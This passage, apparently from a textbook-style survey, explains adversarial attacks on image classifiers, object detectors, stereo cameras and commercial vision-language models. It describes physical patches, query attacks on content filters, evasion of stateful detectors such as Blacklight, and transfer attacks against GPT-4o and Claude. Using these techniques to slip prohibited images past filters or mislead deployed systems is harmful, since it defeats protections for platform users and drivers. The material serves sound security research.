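The penalty could compare probabilities instead of logits, since both rank the classes in the same order. When Carlini and Wagner tried this on MNIST, the success rate fell from 100% to 44% for randomly chosen targets, and to 18% for the hardest targets. This happens because softmax is almost flat far from the boundary. If the target's logit trails by 14, its probability is about one in a million, and raising the logit by 1 adds less than two millionths. Near the boundary, the same rise adds more than 20 percentage points. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large near the boundary, where the search no longer keeps the change to the image small. Logits change almost linearly between the original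 image and the adversarial one, so one value of c works throughout the search.

Flat probabilities can also make a network seem robust when it is not. A training method called defensive distillation made a network's logits roughly 80 times larger, which made most gradients of the probabilities so small that the computer rounded them to zero. Several earlier attacks stalled, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image they tried.

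Probabilities are sometimes a reasonable choice. Cross-entropy takes their logarithm, which undoes much of the flattening, and it succeeded every time in the MNIST comparison, though with changes about 25% larger. The size of the gradient also matters less for attacks that use only its sign. One attack published in 2025, which Shirian and Vadaei used for comparison, deliberately uses the margin between probabilities.

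On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's attack made the network output a randomly chosen label with an average L2 change of 0.33, less than a fifth of the maximum possible when each colour value can change by up to 8/255. A version that minimises the number of altered pixels had to change 13 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The attack was often 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but never took more than a few minutes per image.

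### One pattern for many images

These attacks compute a new change for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) looks for a single change v that alters a network's answer on most images. The algorithm starts with v at zero and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the network still gives an image its original label after v is added, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would push the altered image over the decision boundary, adds that to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It repeats this process over the whole set until v changes the network's answer on enough of the images.

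Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training images to compute v, a single change that can be added to any image, for each of six networks. They limited v to 10 brightness steps out of 255. Each v changed the labels of 78% to 94% of 50,000 other images on the network it was made for, and 39% to 74% on the other five. A v computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still fooled one network on more than 30% of new images. That network assigned most of the altered images one of a few dominant labels, and the researchers suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space.

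A universal perturbation covers the whole picture, so the attacker normally has to alter the image file. A patch replaces only a small part of the picture, but may change that part completely. Anyone can print one and put it in front of a camera. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, computed a patch p for a target label ŷ by solving

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, x, l, t)\big)\Big]$$

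The function A rotates and scales the patch by a random amount t and pastes it into a random photograph x at a random place l. E is the average over these choices. At each step, the program pastes the current patch into a batch of photographs and adjusts the patch's pixels to make the target label more likely on average.

In one demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but labelled it "toaster" with 99% confidence when a printed sticker was placed next to the banana. Brown and colleagues argue that a classifier that must give one label per picture learns to pick the most prominent object, and that the sticker is more prominent to the network than any real object. A picture of a toaster, pasted in at the same size, worked far less well.

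According to its instructions, the sticker works best within 20 degrees of upright. It also had some effect on a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a significant part of the image.

### From image files to objects

An adversarial example computed for one exact set of pixel values often fails when someone prints it and photographs it from a different angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the viewing conditions in the optimisation, and Brown and colleagues adapted their method for the patch. Athalye and colleagues call it expectation over transformation:

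$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(y_t \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, \big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

T is a range of viewing conditions, and each t drawn from it turns the attacker's pattern x′ into a picture a camera might take. The first term rewards the target label y_t. The second penalises visible differences from the original pattern x, measured in LAB, a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people. The constant λ balances the two terms.

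For a solid object, x′ is the colouring of its surface. Athalye and colleagues rendered the object from random angles and distances, varied the brightness, and added camera noise and the colour errors of a 3D printer. At each step they averaged the gradient over 40 such pictures. They then printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The network labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. It had labelled ordinary prints of both objects correctly in every photograph.

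To work under a wider range of conditions, the pattern has to differ more from the original, and the method guarantees nothing outside that range. Athalye and colleagues also tested the turtle on the same network they used to design it, so these figures do not show how well it would fool another network.

### Angle, distance and model

Much recent work attacks object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and label it. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) tested a printed patch worn by a person, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. The patch worked better head-on than from 30 degrees to either side. It worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres, which is much closer than the distance at which a car would need to detect a pedestrian.

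*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) reports a trial of a patch made for one bottle, which the detector normally recognised with over 90% confidence. From 40 centimetres straight ahead, the detector called the patched bottle a chair with 59% confidence. From 50 centimetres at a 10-degree tilt, it called the bottle a television monitor with 35% confidence. On two other bottles, it gave the correct label with 41% and 81% confidence but put the box in the wrong place. The effect was weaker on the bottles the patch had not been made for, but four photographs are too few to establish a success rate.

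Distance can also make an attack look more effective than it is. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (2026) tested a patterned frame intended to confuse number-plate readers. In many of the long-distance photographs, the detector missed the plate even without the frame. A missed plate is therefore evidence that an attack works only if the detector finds the same plate at the same distance without the pattern.

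The success of an attack is harder to predict for complete products than for single models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial traffic-sign systems. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular system, but success rates across all the systems were much lower than academic results had suggested. A likely reason is that many products store the locations of signs they detect. An attack that hides a sign from such a system may have to work during the vehicle's whole approach, since one clear view can be enough for the system to store the sign.

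People are nevertheless trying such patterns on public roads. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (August 2026) reported on a car disguised to confuse Flock surveillance cameras. The researcher, Bill Swearingen, also makes patterned clothing. Tsui (2026) wrote in *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* that the designs can hinder some surveillance algorithms.

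### Stripes that shift distances

Some physical attacks change how far away an object seems without changing its label. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026), by a team led from the University of Florida, describes such an attack on stereo cameras. These cameras have two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and estimates its distance from how far it shifts between them, since closer objects shift more.

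A repeating pattern makes this matching ambiguous, because each stripe looks like the next. If the software matches a stripe with its neighbour, simple geometry gives the error. For a flat pattern facing the camera at distance D, with lenses a distance B apart and stripes that repeat every p, the estimated distance is

$$D' = D \cdot \frac{B}{B - p} \qquad \text{or} \qquad D' = D \cdot \frac{B}{B + p}$$

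depending on which neighbour it picks. With lenses 12 centimetres apart and a stripe pattern that repeats every 6 centimetres, an object 10 metres away seems to be at 20 metres or at 6.7. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the vulnerability to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and to their calibration, both of which can influence the matching.

The researchers could closely control how far away an obstacle appeared by using simple repeating patterns, without computing any gradients. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep networks, a system that combines stereo with laser ranging, and two commercial cameras. On one camera, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. For the driving scenario, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns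 can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving system, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour.

A system fooled in this way may still correctly label the obstacle as a car, so a defence that protects only the label would not help. The same error can occur without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular bars.

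Other groups do optimise their patterns for stereo systems. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating a texture worked poorly once printed, but that leaving regular gaps between the repeats, which turns them into stripes, made the patches much more effective. Its optimised patches fooled two deep stereo models and a commercial camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) designed a texture that covers an entire car and makes it blend into the background in the depth estimate. It also found that a texture made for one stereo model could fool others.

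The effect of a given pattern still depends on the camera. The test vehicle in *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) had lenses 30 centimetres apart, a common spacing for cars. By the formula above, matching the 6-centimetre stripes with their neighbours would make an object at 10 metres appear 12.5 metres away instead of 20. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that existing defences did not stop their attack. They propose comparing how well the competing matches fit, so the software can recognise a repeating pattern and suppress the false distance.

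## Attacking a system by querying it

PGD and similar attacks need the model's parameters, which the operator of an online service usually keeps secret. A black-box attacker can still submit inputs, called queries, and read the model's outputs. The attack is score-based if it uses confidence scores, and decision-based or hard-label if it uses only the top label.

Suppose a content filter gives a picture a 93.1% chance of being prohibited. The attacker brightens a small patch and the score falls to 92.8%, so the attacker knows the change helped. If the filter returns only labels, both answers are "prohibited" and the attacker learns almost nothing. Labels become informative near the decision boundary, where a small change can flip them, so attacks that use only labels, called decision-based attacks, have to find the boundary first. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical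 Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider these attacks more practical than those that need scores, because many commercial systems withhold their scores.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attacker can measure the gradient instead of computing it. To find how a loss L changes with the input value x_i, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the two losses:

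$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h\,e_i) - L(x - h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

Here e_i is a list of zeros with a 1 in position i. If h is 0.01 and the two losses are 1.204 and 1.200, the slope is 0.004/0.02, or 0.2.

This takes two queries per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a full estimate for a single step takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would need about six million. *ZOO* (2017), which adapts Carlini and Wagner's attack to this setting, puts a full estimate at 536,406 queries for the larger images that Inception v3 takes. It avoids most of these queries by estimating the slopes for a small batch of values, changing those values immediately, and then moving on to another batch.

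Later attacks measure slopes along random directions that change every pixel at once. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe one called NES, after the "natural evolution strategies" it borrows from. If the attacker tests each random direction u_i both forwards and backwards, at a distance set by σ (sigma), the estimate is

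$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\; u_i$$

Directions in which the loss rises count positively and those in which it falls count negatively, so the average leans towards the true gradient. With 100 directions and 150,528 input values, the cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient is only about 0.026, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For a single random direction it would typically be 0.0026. The errors of successive steps are unrelated and mostly cancel out, while the small correct parts add up. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that the median NES attack needed 10,213 queries to make an ImageNet network give a randomly chosen wrong label, about a thirtieth of the queries needed to estimate the full gradient once, one input value at a time.

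Square Attack searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It picks a square at a random place in the image, changes the values inside it by the full perturbation budget, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. Each attempt takes one query, and because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction, one attempt can get a whole square right. Even when Feng and colleagues slowed the attack down to get it past two defences, its successful runs on ImageNet averaged only about 170 to 200 queries, with any wrong label counted as a success.

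### Finding the boundary from labels

Boundary Attack, published by Wieland Brendel and colleagues in 2017, was the first attack to use labels alone. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a dog "cat". The attack starts from a photograph of a cat, which already has that label. In each round, the attacker makes a small random change to the image that keeps its distance from the dog photograph about the same, then a small change that brings it closer. If the label is still "cat", the attacker keeps the new image, and otherwise goes back to the old one. The image gradually comes to look like the dog photograph while the label stays "cat". According to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023), the original attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably.

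HopSkipJump (2020) replaces most of this wandering with steps in an estimated direction. It first does a binary search along the line between the current "cat" image and the dog photograph. The attacker queries the midpoint, keeps the half where the label changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length.

At that boundary point the attacker submits n copies, each shifted a little in a random direction u_i, and records φ_i (phi) as +1 if the label is "cat" and −1 if it is not. The direction that leads into the "cat" region is roughly

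$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\phi_i - \bar{\phi}\big)\,u_i$$

where φ̄ is the average of the φ_i. Copies shifted into the "cat" region pull the sum one way, and subtracting the rest pushes it the same way. The attacker then steps off the boundary in this direction. The first step tried in round t is the distance to the dog photograph divided by √t, and the attacker halves it until the label is "cat". A new binary search from there towards the dog usually meets the boundary closer to the dog than before.

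Debenedetti and colleagues compared the two attacks on ImageNet, counting any wrong label as a success and aiming for a median L2 change of 10, a little less than the 12.2 that a budget of 8/255 allows on images of that size. Boundary Attack took a median of 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump 1,752. Forcing a label chosen by the attacker took far more queries in Li and colleagues' tests, which used a different budget, with medians of 69,509 for Boundary Attack and 12,625 for HopSkipJump.

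Under an L-infinity limit, an attack called RayS can search with fewer queries. It changes every input value by the same amount, either up or down, and looks for the pattern of ups and downs that reaches the decision boundary with the smallest change. It reverses one block of the pattern at a time and keeps the reversal if the boundary gets closer. On ImageNet, it reached a median change of 8/255 in 328 queries, compared with 3,591 for HopSkipJump.

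Liu and colleagues improve on this with a starting pattern built from the frequencies present in the image. On one ImageNet network, before any search, the average L-infinity distance to the decision boundary was 0.078 along their pattern and 0.363 along random noise. Against four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, their attack typically needed 10 to 20 queries. These counts are for attacks where any wrong label is a success, with limits on the change to each pixel such as 0.1, which is about 25 brightness steps and three times the usual 8/255.

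The same search can produce a false positive. The attacker starts with an image that a filter blocks and changes it step by step to look more like a harmless one, keeping each change only if the filter still blocks the image. The final image looks like the harmless one, but the filter blocks it.

### When some queries cost more than others

Most papers count all queries equally, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. Someone probing a social network's filter faces other costs. The network simply posts an image that passes, but one that the filter flags may get the account suspended. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

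$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}} \cdot c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}} \cdot c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged the number that the system flags, c₀ the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, they guess that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

Existing attacks look poor by this measure. Between 50% and 84% of the queries in the decision-based attacks tested would have been flagged. Score-based attacks do even worse because they usually start from the prohibited image and stay on the flagged side of the boundary until they succeed.

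A decision-based attacker can make fewer flagged queries when measuring the distance to the boundary. If the line between an innocent image and the prohibited one is divided into 1,000 steps, a binary search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about half of them. The attacker can instead start at the innocent end and move one step at a time until the first flag, which may take 1,000 queries but gets only one flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can take large steps until the first flag, then go back one large step and continue in small ones. This takes at most about 64 queries, two of them flagged.

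Debenedetti and colleagues tried the step-by-step search on a commercial detector of sexual images, with changes of about 32/255, which are visible but leave the content recognisable. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. The modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Facebook restricts an account for a day after seven violations, so on a platform with similar rules the modified attack would need 12 accounts instead of 25. These account counts are calculated rather than tested, since the service they queried expects such images and does not ban users for them.

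Flagged queries are much harder to reduce in HopSkipJump, which spends most of its queries on random shifts around a boundary point, about half of which land on the flagged side. A modified version made 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer flagged queries but 350 to 1,400 times as many queries in total. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) addresses this by choosing the random shifts so that more of them land on the unflagged side, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. An attacker who wants a false positive cannot avoid flagged queries altogether, because only a flag confirms that the image works.

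### Watching for near-duplicates

All these attacks submit many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for such near-duplicates, but this is hard to do quickly. Li and colleagues estimate that comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million earlier ones takes 23 minutes on a six-core server.

Their system, Blacklight, compares short fingerprints instead. For a CIFAR-10 image, it first rounds each of the 3,072 values to levels 50 brightness steps apart, which erases most tiny changes. It then hashes every run of 20 consecutive values, 3,053 runs in all, turning each into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run. The 50 highest hashes form the fingerprint. If more than 25 of them also occur in the fingerprint of an earlier query, Blacklight rejects the new one. A slightly altered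 image keeps most of its runs, and so most of its fingerprint, while unrelated photographs share hardly any hashes. The hashes also depend on a secret random value, so an attacker cannot work out which runs will be in the fingerprint.

Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. It detected every attack, after an average of 2 to 7 queries in most cases and 19 to 48 for Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected the queries it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. Blacklight stores the fingerprints of all users' queries together, so switching accounts does not help an attacker. It empties the store once a day to save space, but an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next day would need about three years, even with the fastest of the five attacks.

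Feng and colleagues got round Blacklight by using its rejections to tune their attack. Their method, OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), first finds how different two queries must be to avoid rejection. For an attack such as NES, it sends a batch of randomly shifted copies of the image and counts the rejections. It tries larger shifts if there are too many and smaller ones otherwise, using binary search to find the smallest shifts that usually pass. The attack then runs with shifts of that size and replaces any query that Blacklight still rejects with a new random one. OARS adjusts the step size in the same way and ends each search for the boundary before successive queries get too close together.

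Six standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, but with OARS they succeeded 81% to 99% of the time there and 38% to 100% of the time on ImageNet. With OARS, NES needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at the prices of commercial services. The largest increase, for HopSkipJump on ImageNet, came to about $18. One stricter Blacklight setting raised the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

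These prices hold only if a rejected query costs no more than any other. OARS provokes rejections on purpose, so a ban after each one would make the attack far more expensive. Li and colleagues decided against banning accounts because it would punish honest users for false positives, while determined attackers could open new accounts.

### Adding the order of the scores

Security cameras also produce long runs of near-identical images. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, found that Blacklight flagged almost every sequence of camera stills they gave it. Their own system first groups similar queries, using coarser rounding than Blacklight and adding randomness to the rounding, which makes it harder to measure how different queries must be to avoid being grouped. Once a group reaches 15 queries, the system takes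 the model's scores in the order the queries arrived and raises the alarm based on a standard statistical test for correlation over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores tend to follow a trend, while those of camera stills should not.

Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of an attack among 7,000 harmless images, 2,000 of them video stills. Averaged over five attacks and rounded to the nearest per cent, their system detected 100% of the attack queries on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It flagged none of the harmless images on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, where the worst case was 9%. Blacklight flagged 31% and 42% of the harmless images respectively, and tuning it to flag none reduced its detection rate to 67% and 54%. A 6% false-positive rate on 7,000 harmless images still produces 420 false alarms for 50 attack queries, which is the base-rate problem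 again.

Lee and colleagues also report that OARS never succeeded against their system. They tested only the first phase, with two attacks, 20 images from each dataset and at most 50,000 queries per image. Twenty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. A stronger reason for caution is that the same two attacks with OARS never beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 in their tests, whereas Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues' version of OARS was evidently weaker in that setting, or they set it up differently, so its failure against the new system is weak evidence of robustness. They tested neither the OARS versions of NES and Square Attack, which had done better against Blacklight on ImageNet, nor an attack designed to hide the trend in the scores.

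Lee and colleagues also describe a simpler way to evade Blacklight that needs little probing. The attacker divides the image into blocks as long as Blacklight's runs and shifts one randomly chosen value in each block by a full rounding step. This changes nearly every hash, and Boundary Attack with this addition evaded Blacklight at its recommended settings. Li and colleagues had tested a related idea, but they required every query to differ from all earlier ones in every hash, and the changes exceeded the budget after 23 queries. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight did not detect their low-query attack either.

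### Many accounts or an offline copy

Some stateful defences keep a separate history for each account and ban an account whose queries are too similar. Feng and colleagues tested one that allows about 50 such queries. When the attacker moved to a new account after each ban, standard attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time without OARS. Square Attack used an average of 2 accounts, and HopSkipJump used an average of 21.

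A query log cannot protect a classifier that runs on the attacker's own device, such as the one that unlocks a phone. If the software does not limit attempts, the attacker can try as many times as computing time allows, and anyone who extracts the parameters can use the white-box attacks. An attacker without a copy of the real model can prepare the input on a surrogate and submit only the finished result. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this avoids flagged queries during the search but succeeds less often, and that training a surrogate on the target's answers also requires flagged queries.

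## Models used to craft attacks

An attacker can train a second network to help attack a classifier. This network can be a surrogate, which stands in for a target the attacker can't inspect, or a generator, which alters an ordinary image without a new search for each image. Attackers often use both, because a generator has to be trained against some model, which may be a surrogate.

### Copying a classifier through its labels

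Biggio and colleagues trained a surrogate on files labelled by a malware detector. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to deep networks on other companies' servers, using only the label returned for each image.

The difficulty is choosing what to ask. When the researchers queried images of random noise, the surrogate failed to learn from the labels. They therefore started with a few realistic images, trained a first surrogate on the target's labels for them, and used that surrogate to construct the next queries:

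$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

Here O(x) is the label the target gave to image x, F_{O(x)} is the surrogate's probability for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. The step changes the image in the direction that most affects the surrogate's output, because training requires more labels where that output varies quickly. The attacker queries the target with the new images, adds them to the old ones, retrains the surrogate and repeats. The collection doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

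The first target was a 95% accurate digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on MNIST images the researchers uploaded. One surrogate, which started from 150 MNIST test images, reached 81% accuracy. Another, which started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, reached only 67%. The researchers attacked both surrogates with FGSM, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84% of the images made with the first surrogate and 79% of those made with the second, so a surrogate evidently didn't need to be very accurate. In a similar test on traffic signs, the less accurate surrogates worked about as well as the more accurate ones.

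Doubling the number of images each round soon requires many queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes a version that needs fewer, because later rounds extend only a random sample of the images. Starting with 100 images, three ordinary rounds followed by seven rounds of 400 new images take 3,600 queries, while ten rounds of doubling take 102,400. Papernot and colleagues combined this sampling with steps that alternate in direction. With 2,000 queries, they made a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassify 95.7% of the altered digits. The original method reached 96.8% with 6,400 queries.

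Just 800 queries and a linear surrogate were enough to cause error rates of 96% on Amazon's service and 89% on Google's. These were easy targets. The researchers had trained both classifiers on MNIST, their accuracy on ordinary digits was only about 92%, and Amazon's was itself linear. The results show that the method works through a commercial interface, but they don't measure the security of the companies' own products.

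### Why attacks carry over and when they fail

An attack can transfer even if the surrogate only loosely resembles the target. In the earlier example, a linear score had 1,000 inputs that could each shift it by 0.001. Changes that all pushed the same way moved the score by 1.0, while random changes moved it by about 0.03. Suppose the surrogate's weights have the same sign as the target's for 60% of the inputs. Then 600 changes push the score in the intended direction and 400 push it the other way, so it moves by 0.2, more than six times as far as with random changes.

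Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their surrogates were correlated with those of the targets, as one would expect if the networks had learned many of the same non-robust features. The "bugs" that Crawford and colleagues identified are specific to one set of weights and do not transfer. An attack meant to produce a particular wrong label is harder to transfer than one meant to produce any wrong label, because both networks must associate the same change with the same class.

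The usual remedies try to keep the attack from depending too closely on one surrogate. The attacker can average the gradients of an ensemble of surrogates. If each gradient is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part, averaging three of them leaves the shared part intact and shrinks the unrelated part to about 58% of its size. The attacker can also randomly crop, resize or shift the image before each step, so that the attack cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Momentum adds a fading sum of earlier gradients to the current one, which reduces the influence of directions that help only briefly. Carlini and Wagner's larger confidence margin has a similar purpose.

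An attacker can also use a surrogate to get past a defence that only hides the target's gradients. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with changes of 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. FGSM succeeded 10% of the time with the target's own gradients and 39% of the time with a surrogate's, so the target's gradients were misleading. When they trained the network on changes of 0.3, both attacks at that size succeeded only about 1% of the time.

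### From open image encoders to commercial models

Attackers no longer need to train their own surrogate, because they can use CLIP, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn pictures and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together, so CLIP can classify an image by comparing its embedding with those of the names of any set of classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as the only surrogate for attacking unrelated classifiers.

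Much recent work targets vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text. These models pass the picture through an image encoder and feed the result to a language model. For commercial models the attacker usually doesn't know which encoder they use. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, attacked several of them with three versions of CLIP and no queries to the targets. Their method, M-Attack, looks for a change δ that makes a source image x resemble an unrelated target image z to all three encoders:

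$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \cos\Big(f_j\big(T(x+\delta)\big),\; f_j\big(T'(z)\big)\Big)$$

Each f_j is an encoder, and cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. T and T′ are random crops, enlarged to full size and redrawn at each of 300 steps. Cropping the source image is essential. Without any cropping, the attack produced the highest similarity between the two images' surrogate embeddings but the lowest success rate on the commercial models, as would be expected if it had overfitted to CLIP.

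The researchers asked each commercial model to describe the altered source image and the target image, then had a language model rate how similar the two descriptions were. They counted a score above 0.3 as a success. On 100 images, the success rates were:

| Largest change per pixel value | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 8/255 | 82% | 46% | 5% |
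| 16/255 | 95% | 78% | 29% |

The 95% depends on a lenient criterion. Li, Zhao and colleagues also labelled each target image with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". At the largest budget, GPT-4o's description matched at least half of the keywords for 54% of the images and all of them for 13%. Models that reason in text before answering did no better against the attack. It succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's o1. On Claude 3.7, it succeeded 35% of the time with extended thinking and 37% without it. This is probably because the models reason from the image encoder's output, which is already wrong.

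*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports results on newer models for M-Attack-V2, an improved version of M-Attack. The attack succeeded on 60% of images with GPT-6 Astra, 61% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. No earlier attack in the comparison, including the original M-Attack, exceeded 45% on either GPT model, but the best of them reached 85% to 87% on the Claude model. OpenAI's models thus seem to have become harder to fool in this way and Anthropic's easier, so a vendor's results for one generation of models are a poor guide to the next.

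An attacker who only wants a wrong description doesn't need a target image. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) write a short caption for the picture, use CLIP to find the regions that match the caption, and concentrate the changes there. The budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, so some pixels can change by more. When asked to sort CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes, GPT-4o mislabelled 32.0% of the altered images and 2.2% of the unaltered ones, and Gemini 2.0 mislabelled 31.8% and 8.0%.

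To attack image descriptions, Zhang and colleagues added an ensemble of three CLIP encoders and random variation of the input. A judge model, shown the original pictures, then rejected 80.0% of GPT-4o's descriptions of the altered images, 66.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's and 81.7% of the newer GPT-5.4's. Without the ensemble and the variation, the attack succeeded on GPT-4o and Gemini at most about 20% of the time, even with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

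Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the choice of surrogate matters. The open model LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder, and attacks computed on that encoder succeeded 55.4% of the time. The rate fell to 36.6% with a smaller CLIP encoder, 34.2% with SigLIP (trained by Google in a related way), and 19.6% with DINOv2 (trained on images without captions). On 100 altered chest X-rays, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong diagnosis for 61%. They do not report its error rate on the original X-rays, so it is unclear how many of these errors the attack caused.

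*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of the altered images also fooling the browser versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one, all three describe a panda as a dog, and in another they describe a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples and do not establish a success rate.

### Networks that output attacks

All the attacks so far search for a new change for each image, or for one change that fits many. A generator learns to produce a suitable change for any image it receives. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained such a network g against a fixed classifier f by minimising

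$$\sum_{x}\; \beta\, L_X\big(g(x),\, x\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, f(x)\big)$$

The first term is a similarity loss, the L2 distance between the output image and the original. With only this term, the generator would learn to copy its input. The second term penalises the generator unless the classifier gives the chosen wrong label t, but on its own it would allow any image that the classifier labels t. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms.

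The second term is also meant to preserve the order of the other classes. Baluja and Fischer take the classifier's original probabilities, set the target class to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescale them all to add up to 1. For the photograph with 84% for cat, 11% for dog and 4% for lorry, the goal for the target "dog" is about 59% dog, 39% cat and 2% lorry. The term penalises any departure from these figures. This discourages the generator from erasing the cat, since "cat" must remain a close second.

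On MNIST, one generator design produced the chosen label for 69% of images when β was 0.010. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 96% but made the digits less faithful to the originals. Against an ImageNet network, generators that redrew the whole image succeeded for 57% to 92% of images, depending on the design and the target class. Generators that only added a change to the image did worse, and failed almost completely for the target "volcano". Some of these produced what was in effect a universal perturbation, adding nearly the same pattern to every image, such as the faint outline of a football.

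The attacks transferred poorly. A generator trained against one MNIST network made that network output the target label 82.5% of the time, but succeeded only 8% to 29% of the time on four others. The rate was 16% on the one that differed from the first network only in its random starting weights. When Baluja and Fischer trained the generator against three networks at once, its success rate on the two networks not used in training rose from 16% to 35% and from 29% to 64%.

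### Adding a judge of realism

L2 distance is a crude measure of whether an image looks natural. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added another network to judge this. Their method, AdvGAN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, in which a generator competes with a discriminator that tries to tell its output from real data. The word "adversarial" has a different meaning here, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, since an ordinary GAN does not attack any classifier. AdvGAN's generator G outputs a change to add to the image, and trains on the sum of three losses:

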